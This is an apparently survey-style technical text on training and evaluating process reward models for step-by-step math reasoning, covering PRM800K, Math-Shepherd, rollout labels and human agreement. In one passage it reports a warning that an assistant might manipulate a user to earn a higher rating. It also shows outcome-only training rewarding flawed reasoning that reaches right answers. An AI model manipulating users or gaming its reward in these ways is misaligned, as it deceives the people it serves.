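A scorer can get a perfect ECE without reading the solutions. In the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, 24.1% of the solutions are sound, so a program that gave every solution a 0.241 chance of being sound would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.183, whereas a scorer that was always certain and right would get 0. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports ECE but does not rank scorers by it, relying instead on the Brier score and log-loss, a similar measure.

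The labels $c_i$ don't have to come from people. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares step scores with the success rate of rollouts (completions sampled from a partial answer). This tests how well the scores estimate the probability of success, so the slip in the earlier worked example should score 0.4, even if every expert would mark it wrong.

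### Agreement outside mathematics

Since 2025 several groups have measured how well people agree on steps in other subjects.

| Study | What people judged | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GRACE* | Whether a step is faithful to a source text | – | 0.82 |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether an action helps, harms or does neither | 89.1% | 0.77 |
| *MedPRMBench* | Whether a step of medical reasoning is wrong | 84.7% | 0.69 |
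| *DDX-TRACE* | How important a diagnostic step is | 75.2% | 0.36 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Whether a physics solution contains an error | 85.9% | – |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Which step has the first error | 43.4% | – |

People agree fairly well on whether a solution contains an error, but much less on where the first error is or how much a step matters. The physicists' agreement rises from 43.4% to 64.3% if a verdict one step away also counts as a match. These figures are rough because they come from a pilot with six annotators and 18 solutions. Exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and abandons it, caused the most disagreement. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that counts false statements made while trying a bad idea as errors, but not the attempt itself.

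The other figures were obtained under varying conditions. Fan and colleagues showed their annotators labels from three language models, because people in pilot studies had been inconsistent on the more complicated tasks. The final labels matched each model's only 67% to 72% of the time, so the annotators didn't just copy, but seeing the same suggestions may still have made them agree more often. In *MedPRMBench*, language models inserted the errors into correct reasoning, and such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. Sun and colleagues let annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons, twice if needed, and then discarded about 15% of solutions. Annotators were unanimous on 72% to 92% of the rest, depending on the subject, but they reached this agreement after discussion, so it shouldn't be compared with the independent first verdicts in ProcessBench.

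The labels are least reliable for solutions that reach the right answer through an error. A PRM has most to add on these solutions, because a check of the final answer would miss the error. Yeadon and colleagues found 24 of them in their main study, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 because it was disputed.

### How high a model can score

Disagreement among experts limits how well any scorer can match them, but the limit is not the rate at which they match each other. Suppose each expert has a probability $q$ of giving the verdict that a perfect judge would give on whether a solution contains an error, and that experts err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

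$$p_o = q^2 + (1 - q)^2.$$

The physicists' agreement of 85.9% gives a $q$ of about 0.92, so a perfect scorer would match a single physicist about 92% of the time, more often than another physicist would. If the label were the majority verdict of three physicists, the figure would be $q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$, or about 98%. The attainable score therefore rises with the number of verdicts behind each label, and a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without detecting anything they missed. The limit is much lower for naming the exact step. Two experts who are both right must name the same step, so $q^2$ can be no higher than their agreement rate of 0.434. That makes $q$ at most 0.66, and a perfect scorer would name the same step as a single physicist at most about two-thirds of the time.

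For ProcessBench, the agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how one of its own experts would have scored. When a fourth expert settled a case, one of the first three must have been in the minority. When it took a fifth, two of the first four were. On flawed Omni-MATH solutions, 25.6% needed the fourth and 26.6% the fifth, so one of the first three, picked at random, matched the final label with probability

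$$0.478 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.256) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.266) \approx 0.78.$$

The same calculation for solutions without errors gives 0.92, and combining the two results gives a first-error F1 of about 85. The F1 on GSM8K is 92, and the average over the four test sets is about 88. OpenAI's o1-mini already averaged 87.9 in 2024. The estimate favours the experts because their own verdicts helped to set the labels and the solutions they disagreed about most were excluded. Zheng and colleagues also warn that some labels are probably wrong, mainly on the harder problems, so a model that scores well above 88 may be losing some of its remaining points to labelling mistakes.

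A single overall figure can hide where a model fails. Elangovan and colleagues studied sentence pairs for which five people had each judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. Over all the pairs, people agreed with each other at an α of 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 3 agreed with the human majority at 0.72, so the model appeared to do as well as a person. But on the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed, the model reached only 0.83 against their 1.00. It made up the difference on the most disputed pairs, where people agreed with each other at 0.04 and the model agreed with their majority at 0.37. The comparison favours the model there, because a majority label varies less than individual labels do. Even random labels score little worse than people on such pairs, because the people already disagree with each other.

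They therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes the comparison fairer by comparing each model with one annotator held out from the group, as one would compare another human annotator. Agreement between the models and the held-out annotator fell sharply on texts that divided people. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the usefulness of reasoning steps. Its model judge agreed with the consensus of two experts on 88% of steps, and the study reports this alongside the agreement between the two experts. The equivalent for a benchmark like ProcessBench would be to keep the rejected solutions with all five verdicts and report a model's results on them separately.

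Averaging ratings that disagree makes less sense when the question is about perception, such as how readable a passage is. If half the readers find a paragraph clear and half find it confusing, no single label is correct. Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the distribution of human ratings with the distribution of the model's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. A model that always rated that paragraph as middling would match the readers' average but do badly on this measure.

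## Training on step labels from people

The most direct way to build a scorer that judges steps as people do is to have people label steps and train the scorer to predict their labels. DeepMind tried this in 2022 and found that it did little to improve final answers, but OpenAI found a clear benefit in 2023 using far more labels.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied what goes wrong when training checks only a model's final answers. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model to measure two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution still contains a wrong step. To estimate reasoning error, two people read each of 200 correctly answered solutions per model.

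Some of the models learned only from final answers. They started with five worked examples in the prompt, wrote solutions to the training problems, and trained on the solutions that ended in the right number. Others first learned to imitate the step-by-step solutions people wrote for GSM8K. At test time each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model's scores picked the answer.

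| What the policy learned from | What picked the answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Right final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| People's solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| People's solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
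| People's solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, imitating people's solutions gave about the same final-answer error as training on final answers (22.3% against 23.5%), although a written solution gives the model hundreds of tokens to learn from and a final answer gives it between one and four. Imitation gave a much lower reasoning error, at 11.4% against 19.8%. The gap can be larger on this measure because reasoning error counts only solutions with right final answers. A check of the final answer accepts all of these, so training on that check reinforces any wrong steps they contain. One model trained this way, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, wrote that there are "2 days in a day", doubled the daily figure and got the right answer.

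The ORM also learned only from final answers, yet a policy trained on the solutions it rated highest had a reasoning error of 5.5%, against 12.4% for one trained directly on right answers. The ORM in these experiments made a prediction after every step. Its predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, so it was in effect a rough PRM trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to recognise a sound step more easily than it can solve the problem itself and compare answers. They warn that this result may not carry over to other tasks, where bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates a user into giving it a higher rating.

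That left little for the real PRM to add, and the small differences between the two scorers are mostly noise. The PRM's reasoning error of 3.5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 6.5%, depending on whether one reader or both must report a mistake for it to count. The experiment was also a small test of human labels, since the PRM learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions with 9,856 steps in total. Because there was so little data, the researchers started the PRM from the parameters of the finished ORM.

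Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed an entrance test, which required them to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect, or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers then dropped four of the 21 because their labels agreed too rarely with the others'. They also gave up on asking annotators to correct the bad step, since they could not explain precisely enough what they wanted.

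The remaining annotators named the same first mistake 92% of the time (κ of 0.915), but they labelled solutions to problems that the model usually got wrong, where the mistake tends to be obvious. On the test solutions, which all had right answers, two readers agreed 87% of the time on whether there was any mistake, with a κ of only 0.34. The reasoning errors in the table are therefore based on much less reliable judgements than the PRM's training data.

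### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems (MATH) and about 80 times as many labels. Their labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. Under the instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also moves the solution forward, and all other steps are negative.

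The labels therefore mix two targets for a step score. Roughly, a step is negative if it is incorrect, and a correct step is neutral or positive depending on whether a person thinks it makes progress. Line 3 of the boat solution, a restated fact, would be neutral. Elsewhere in the paper, Lightman and colleagues say neutral is for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one, although the instructions imply that a misleading step should be negative. This inconsistency barely affected their main result, which changed by less than a percentage point when they counted neutral steps as wrong instead of right.

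Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one method. In the first phase, which produced about 40,000 labels, they judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This often led to long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but did not advance the solution. In the second phase, labellers read finished solutions and stopped at the first negative step.

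Stopping at the first mistake limited the labelling effort, since anyone checking a solution has to look for that mistake anyway. It also made the comparison with an outcome reward model (ORM) fairer, because step labels carry the same information as a whole-solution label when the solution is sound and add only the location of the first mistake when it is flawed.

The second phase ran in ten rounds. In each round, the generator (the policy that wrote the solutions) produced many attempts at every problem, and the latest PRM ranked them. Labellers then received the highest-ranked attempts whose final answer was wrong. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these attempts, so their labels were likely to be useful for training. After each round, the researchers retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

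Before joining the second phase, labellers had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed more test questions into the real work and removed labellers whose quality fell too low. They collected 1,085,590 labels in all. After discarding the test items and the steps that labellers could not judge, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

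The 75% threshold was the minimum for admitting labellers, so the typical labeller presumably did better, though nobody can infer the actual error rate from it. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, read too much into the threshold when they conclude that up to a quarter of the labels may be wrong.

The choice of solutions to label may matter more than the labellers' mistakes. Only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, though 73.1% of the steps are. For nearly all the incorrect solutions, the labeller could see that the final answer was wrong and so knew there was a mistake to find. The data therefore contain few solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which are the ones on which a PRM is most useful.

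### From labels to a scorer

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model. The trainer feeds it the problem and the whole solution at once, with a line break or another marker at the end of each step. The model computes an output at every token, but the trainer uses only the output at the last token of each step. That output depends only on the step and the text before it, so a single pass through the text yields a score for every step.

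The trainer masks all the other tokens. In the code Lambert prints, it does this by giving them the placeholder label −100, which excludes them from the loss. The PRM still takes these tokens as input, but its outputs at those positions don't affect training.

Write $p_i$ for the PRM's probability that step $i$ is right, $c_i$ for the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $m$ for the last step with a label. The loss for one solution is the cross-entropy

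$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\,c_i \log p_i + (1 - c_i)\log(1 - p_i)\,\big].$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each step. A right step costs $-\log p_i$, and a wrong one costs $-\log(1 - p_i)$. Suppose a half-trained PRM reads the boat solution and outputs these (invented) probabilities:

| Line | Label | PRM's probability that it is right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
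| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 7 to 10 | none | – | 0 |

The total is 1.42, and line 6 accounts for 85% of it. Training changes the parameters to reduce the total, and the push on each step's output is proportional to $p_i - c_i$. This push is 0.70 downwards at line 6 and only 0.10 upwards at line 4. If the PRM later gives line 6 a probability of 0.20 and the other probabilities stay the same, the total falls to 0.44. An ORM, for which every line has the label 1, would instead learn to raise the score of line 6.

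Multiplying the PRM's probabilities that lines 1 to 5 are right and that line 6 is wrong gives $e^{-1.42}$, or 0.24, so the total also gives the probability the PRM assigns to the first mistake being in line 6. Gadetsky and colleagues state the goal of training as making the true position of the first mistake as probable as possible.

With three labels, the loss for a step is the negative logarithm of the probability the PRM assigns to the labeller's choice. Suppose the labeller marks line 3 neutral, and the PRM assigns 0.60 to positive, 0.35 to neutral and 0.05 to negative. The loss is 1.05, almost as much as for missing the mistake in line 6, although the PRM assigns only a 5% probability to the line being wrong. If positive and neutral were merged into one label for training, the loss would be 0.05. Lightman and colleagues trained on all three labels and merged positive and neutral only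 when they computed scores.

They trained on the data twice at low learning rates, because turning a text generator into a classifier is a large change and training was otherwise unstable.

### What the labels bought in 2023

To test the PRM, Lightman and colleagues had the generator write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out of training. The PRM's top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The PRM clearly beat both majority voting and an ORM, which did only slightly better than majority voting. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

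One problem is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in only about one of every thousand attempts, but the PRM still ranked a correct derivation first. The PRM missed subtler mistakes. Another problem is to find the probability that two bags have the same contents after Alice moves a random ball from her bag into Bob's and Bob moves a random ball back. The generator counted only one way for Bob to return a ball of the colour Alice moved, although he then has two balls of that colour, and the PRM accepted the count.

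These scorers had learned from very different data. The ORM trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many as PRM800K contains and none of them the same. Training it on PRM800K's solutions would have been no fairer, since so many of those have wrong answers. The researchers therefore ran a controlled comparison on a smaller scale. People would have been too expensive, so the large PRM took their place as labeller. Small models, pretrained with about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4, trained on identical sets of solutions with one of three kinds of label:

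- the large PRM's verdict on each step, up to the first mistake
- the large PRM's verdict on the whole solution, which counts as right only if every step does
- an automatic check of the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every training set size, from one solution per problem to 200. The large PRM's whole-solution verdicts gave the second-best results, presumably because that PRM detects bad reasoning behind right answers. The gap between the two is the paper's best evidence for step labels, because the labeller and the solutions are the same and step labels add only the location of the mistake. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a scorer learns little from a label that only marks another solution as wrong.

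This comparison keeps the number of solutions equal, but not the work needed to label them. A program can check a final answer with very little compute, while a person has to read every line up to the mistake. Lightman and colleagues' curves suggest that a few step labels are about as useful as many answer checks. The researchers think this is why the DeepMind experiment, with 1,560 labelled solutions, found so little difference in final answers.

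The researchers used the same small-scale setup to estimate the benefit of choosing which solutions to label. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem, then used it to rank 1,000 solutions to each problem by how convincing they were. Four-fifths of the new training set were the most convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. They estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random.

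The large PRM did the labelling here too, so the 2.6-fold figure was not measured with human labels. A model can label a convincing mistake as easily as an obvious one, but people may take longer over it and get it wrong more often. The procedure behind the figure also left out a step used in collecting PRM800K, which was to retrain the ranking model between rounds. When the researchers tried retraining in this experiment, training became unstable and the results were no better.

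Finally, they tested the large scorers on exams released after the generator's training data were compiled, using the scores to choose among 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
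| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The AP exams are for American high-school students taking college-level courses, and the AMC is a mathematics competition. More than half of the questions are mathematics. On the 105 chemistry and physics questions, the PRM's choices were right 87 times and the majority vote's 80 times, a lead that could be partly luck. These questions also involve much calculation, so they only mildly test whether a PRM trained on mathematics can judge other subjects.

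### How far the conclusion reaches

Lightman and colleagues concluded that step labels train much more reliable reward models than outcome labels do, where "reliable" meant better at picking solutions with correct final answers. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, they did not have people check whether the reasoning in the chosen solutions was sound. A reward model can do well on their test by ranking solutions correctly, even if it often misidentifies which step contains the mistake.

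The OpenAI researchers also didn't train the generator on the PRM's scores, so their results don't show how reliable the PRM remains when a policy learns from it. Uesato and colleagues trained policies on PRM scores and on ORM scores. For a policy that had first learned to imitate people's solutions, PRM training cut the final-answer error from 41.1% to 34.4% when the policy gave one answer per problem, and ORM training cut it to 31.2%. With 96 solutions per problem to choose from, the two policies were about level. This experiment used so few labels and such easy problems that it doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but neither experiment showed that human step labels improve a policy more than final-answer labels do in reinforcement learning.

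All of PRM800K is mathematics, and one family of models wrote all of its solutions. In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, OpenAI said it was unknown how broadly the results would generalise beyond mathematics. The solutions are also dated, because they contain the mistakes of a model from early 2023. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) observe in *OPV* that models which don't reason at length before answering make fairly elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones.

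### Human step labels since 2023

Later collections are smaller. In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) had people label 8,504 solutions, containing about 36,000 steps. Most of the problems ask whether one statement follows from another when both contain numbers, and some of the statements come from news stories and Reddit posts. The labels were the same three used in PRM800K, but with a clearer definition of neutral as a step that is correct but doesn't help to reach the right conclusion. GPT-3.5, which wrote most of the solutions, made too few mistakes to train on, so they added steps from weaker models and repeated the neutral and negative examples two or three times in the training data.

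Wu and colleagues collected over 40,000 expert annotations on mathematics problems from school to undergraduate level. Each annotation gives the position of the first mistake, if any, and a short explanation. Reasoning models by then wrote such long and meandering solutions that checking them line by line was slow, so a language model first cut each solution down to the steps that led to its answer. This saved labour, but because the experts judged a summary, any mistake it left out would go unmarked.

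Wu and colleagues chose which solutions the experts should read by having their current scorer check each one several times. They sent the experts the solutions on which its verdicts varied most, along with a few on which it was consistent, in case it was consistently wrong. OpenAI instead looked for solutions where the scorer was confident but mistaken. Wu and colleagues' method also works for proofs and other problems without a final answer to check.

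Without seeing reference answers, the untrained model gave exactly the right verdict on 61.7% of a held-out set of solutions. This fell to 60.9% after the first stage of annotation and training, then rose to 64.4% after the second and 71.9% at the end. Each stage added data and further training as well as a new selection, so the rise can't be attributed to the selection alone.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, compared targeted selection of solutions for labelling with random selection. They gave one PRM several output layers and selected solutions where these layers disagreed or their average score was near the midpoint between correct and incorrect. With half the labels, the PRM had the same first-error F1 on ProcessBench (67.3) as one trained on all 100,000 solutions, and scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on the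 same number of randomly selected labels. But a language model supplied the labels, as in the OpenAI experiment, so there is still no good measurement of how much work selection saves human labellers.

Experts now label steps largely for benchmarks. Labelling the steps in Pandit and colleagues' benchmark of difficult mathematics took more than 500 hours. Most of the annotators had advanced degrees in the subject, and the labels went through three rounds of review after the first pass. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes human labels as a standard for checking cheaper ones and as a starting point for methods that produce more. As of August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still named getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work as the central difficulty for PRMs.

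People don't need to label steps when a program can check every one. Pisano and Navigli generated about 985,000 labelled steps from planning puzzles such as stacking blocks or the Tower of Hanoi. Software that finds the shortest solution graded each move on a five-point scale: 0 for an impossible move, 0.25 for one that makes the goal unreachable, 0.5 for one that has to be undone, 0.75 for a valid detour and 1 for a move on a shortest path. Like the labels in PRM800K, these grades combine correctness with progress, but they follow exact rules. Adding the puzzles to PRM800K and to a set of automatically labelled mathematics improved the PRMs, most of all outside mathematics. The method requires rules that define the possible moves and the goal, which most reasoning in ordinary language lacks.

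## Labels from finishing the answer many times

A program can often check a solution's final answer even when it can't check the steps. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this check to label every step. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many of these rollouts reached the known answer. They defined a good step as one with the potential to lead to the right answer, so people don't have to read the steps to label them.

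Suppose the model produces $N$ rollouts from step $i$ and $K_i$ of them end in the right answer. The count gives two possible labels:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K_i}{N}, \qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K_i \ge 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } K_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The soft label is an estimate of the probability of success. A PRM can train on either label with the same cross-entropy loss used for human labels.

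### Math-Shepherd in 2023

Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, each wrote 15 solutions to every training problem in GSM8K and MATH. Another 7-billion-parameter model then finished each partial solution eight times. This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions and, at six or seven steps each, took roughly 20 million rollouts. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn them by predicting one of two marker words after each step.

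They tested it by choosing among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, with these results:

| Policy | Majority vote | Vote weighted by ORM | PRM's top choice | Vote weighted by PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 39.4% | 42.0% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| LLemma-34B | 44.2% | 45.4% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 45.4% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.1% |

In weighted voting, the PRM beat the ORM by 1.1 to 3.2 points. On GSM8K, the PRM's top choice beat the ORM's by 0.7 to 1.4 points. When Wang and colleagues used the PRM's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH with one answer per problem. Training on ORM scores gave 31.3%.

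The PRM also chose better MATH answers than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This doesn't show that rollout labels are more accurate, because Wang and colleagues also had four times as much data. Their training solutions also came from models like the ones they tested, whereas GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K.

### How the labels go wrong

If the policy succeeds from a step with probability $p$, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts. Suppose $N$ is eight. If the policy succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step on a hard problem, all eight rollouts fail with probability $0.9^8$, so the step is labeled wrong 43% of the time. If the policy repairs a wrong step 20% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^8$, so the step is labeled right 83% of the time.

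More rollouts reduce the first error and increase the second:

| Rollouts | Correct step marked wrong | Wrong step marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
| 16 | 19% | 97% |
| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with ones obtained by having a 70-billion-parameter model finish the solutions. With four rollouts, hard labels matched the human labels on 86% of steps, but agreement fell with more rollouts. The researchers suspected that extra rollouts were causing wrong steps to be labelled as correct. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

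Soft labels don't solve the problem in the example. With enough rollouts, the correct step's soft label approaches 0.1 and the wrong step's approaches 0.2, so the wrong step ranks higher. Any cut-off on the number of successes will also pass the wrong step more often than the correct one. Labels can also be wrong because a rollout counts as a success even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, as the boat solution did.

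Which error is more common depends on the policy. In *SPARE* (2026), Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych compared rollout labels with their own labels on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions. The rollouts came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the rollout labels were right for 87.3% of the GSM8K steps but only 76.4% of the MATH steps. Most of the mislabelled steps were correct ones. When a step corresponded to a single step of the reference solution, the rollout labels were right for 85% of the wrong steps and 67% of the correct ones. When judging a step meant combining several reference steps, they were right for only 51% of the correct ones. This is probably because the model often couldn't finish a solution that had started well. After fine-tuning, it solved only about a fifth of MATH problems.

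### Finding the first error by halving

Sampling eight rollouts from every step takes a lot of compute, much of it unnecessary if the aim is only to find the first error. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) find the first error by repeated halving. They start with a solution whose final answer is wrong and sample rollouts from its midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, they treat the first half as sound and search the second. If all fail, they search the first half. They repeat this until the remaining stretch is short enough to count as one step.

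In their illustration, the search takes three checks to find the error, which is in step 7. A quarter of the rollouts from the end of step 4 succeed, so the search moves on to step 6, where half succeed, and then to step 7, where none do. For a solution with $M$ steps and $k$ rollouts per check, the search needs about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of about $kM$. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per check, that is 32 instead of 128.

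The search relies on rollouts sometimes succeeding before the first error and never after it. If the policy repairs the error 20% of the time, a check placed after the error passes 83% of the time. The search then moves permanently to later steps, and the error is labelled "right". If rollouts from a correct midpoint succeed 10% of the time, the check there fails 43% of the time, and the search labels a correct step as wrong. When every step gets its own rollouts, one misleading check need not affect which other steps are checked.

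Luo and colleagues also keep the rollouts and search them in turn, which produces a tree of partial solutions that share their opening steps. They give priority to short rollouts that end in a wrong answer when most others from the same point succeed, because these contain mistakes the policy can usually avoid. OpenAI followed a similar idea when it chose convincing wrong answers for its labellers. Luo and colleagues aim to divide each solution into about 16 pieces, which don't have to follow line breaks.

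The same amount of computation produced 15 million labels by repeatedly halving solutions and reusing rollouts, and 200,000 by checking every step, a 75-fold difference. Repeatedly halving a 16-step solution to find the first error takes about four checks instead of 16, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts.

The benefit to final answers was much smaller. Luo and colleagues report that their method raised a Gemini Pro model's score on MATH from 51% to 69.4%, but a plain majority vote over the same 64 solutions reached 67.2%. With a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, the PRM-weighted vote scored 58.2% and the majority vote 54.7%.

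### Soft or hard labels

Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between training on hard and soft labels, but Luo and colleagues found that soft labels worked better. In Luo and colleagues' tests, PRMs trained on soft labels classified individual steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels and 64.2% for those trained to rank alternative next steps.

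Zhang and colleagues, on the Qwen team, ran a larger comparison of hard and soft labels in 2025. They sampled eight rollouts per step for about 3 million solutions and discarded all steps after the first one from which all eight rollouts failed. Models trained on the two kinds of label performed almost equally at first, and both had a first-error F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench. The team then kept only the 1.5 million solutions for which a model judge agreed with the rollouts about where the error was. On this filtered data, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones, both at finding errors and at choosing answers.

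They give two reasons against soft labels. First, a step is either correct or not, so giving a correct step a soft label of 0.4 blurs the distinction the PRM is supposed to learn. Second, eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of the success probability. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error of the soft label is about 0.18, and halving it would take 32 rollouts.

Filtering may matter because it keeps only the data on which the judge and the rollouts agree. In that data, the hard labels are close to labels for correctness, but the soft labels still vary with how hard the rest of the problem is for the policy. Before filtering, both kinds are so noisy that the difference is hard to see, which is also the Qwen team's explanation.

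Soft labels are easier to justify when the target is success probability. Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer with two outputs in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*. One output learned step correctness from a model judge's labels, and the other learned success probability from rollouts. They added the two outputs to choose an answer. Soft labels for the second output beat hard ones in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Luo and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the Qwen team's, because Luo and colleagues also tested step correctness, though on a small set of steps.

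### Where to put the threshold

In the Qwen team's tests on unfiltered data, the best rule for hard labels was to call a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. The team tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and the models got worse at both finding errors and choosing answers as the threshold rose. This happened even though a higher threshold, such as requiring half the rollouts to succeed, would catch more of the mistakes that a policy occasionally repairs.

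That rule can easily label a wrong step as correct. Suppose the policy reaches the right answer 30% of the time from a correct step and 20% of the time from a wrong one.

| Successes required out of 8 | Correct step marked wrong | Wrong step marked right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 81% | 6% |

The stricter rule catches almost every repaired mistake, but it also rejects four out of five correct steps. On a hard problem, success probabilities are low from the first line, so a strict threshold would mark whole solutions as wrong. The Qwen team's results suggest that rejecting correct steps harms training more than accepting some wrong ones. The balance could differ for a policy that solves most of its problems and repairs most of its mistakes.

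The threshold can also vary with the problem. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, measure the policy's success rate when it starts from the question alone, and mark a step as wrong if rollouts from that step do worse. They weight the rollouts by how improbable their wording was under the policy, so this is only roughly a comparison of success rates. A correct step on a hard problem can then pass with a low success rate, and an early mistake on an easy problem can be marked wrong even though the policy often recovers from it.

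### Cheaper estimates

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 reduce the number of rollouts or avoid them. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, vary the number from step to step. They start with six rollouts and sort them into three groups by length and how confident the policy was. They then add rollouts to whichever group has the least certain success rate, and stop once the estimate is precise enough or the total reaches 32. Steps with an estimated success probability between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

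Varying the number of rollouts is efficient because the standard error of a share, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, depends on the success probability $p$. The error is 0.11 for a probability of 0.5 with 20 rollouts, and also 0.11 for a probability of 0.1 with seven. A fixed budget of 16 rollouts would give errors of 0.125 and 0.075, using more rollouts than needed for the easier estimate. The scheme suits soft labels, which Ma and colleagues use. It would suit hard labels less well, because they depend on telling a success probability of zero from one slightly above it, and all six initial rollouts fail 53% of the time when the true probability is 0.1.

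The PRM that Ma and colleagues trained on these labels generally chose better answers than the PRMs they compared it with. Its results on MATH are weak evidence, though, because the researchers list the 500-problem MATH test set as a source of training problems as well as a test.

Han and colleagues save rollouts by using the policy's uncertainty to choose which step to check first. They measure uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens in each step. In a solution with a wrong answer, they first sample rollouts from the step where uncertainty rose most. On average, they checked only 1.3 to 1.5 steps per solution before one failed the test. For the same 1,500 solutions, they checked 52% fewer steps and generated 40% fewer tokens than with a form of halving that also adjusts the number of rollouts. PRMs trained on the two sets of labels were almost equally good at finding first errors,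 with F1 scores of 40.3 and 40.7. A PRM trained on data with randomly chosen error positions had an F1 of 23.5.

The method looks for the most uncertain error, which may not be the first, and labels everything before it as correct. It also treats every step as correct if the final answer is right, so it would miss the error in the boat solution.

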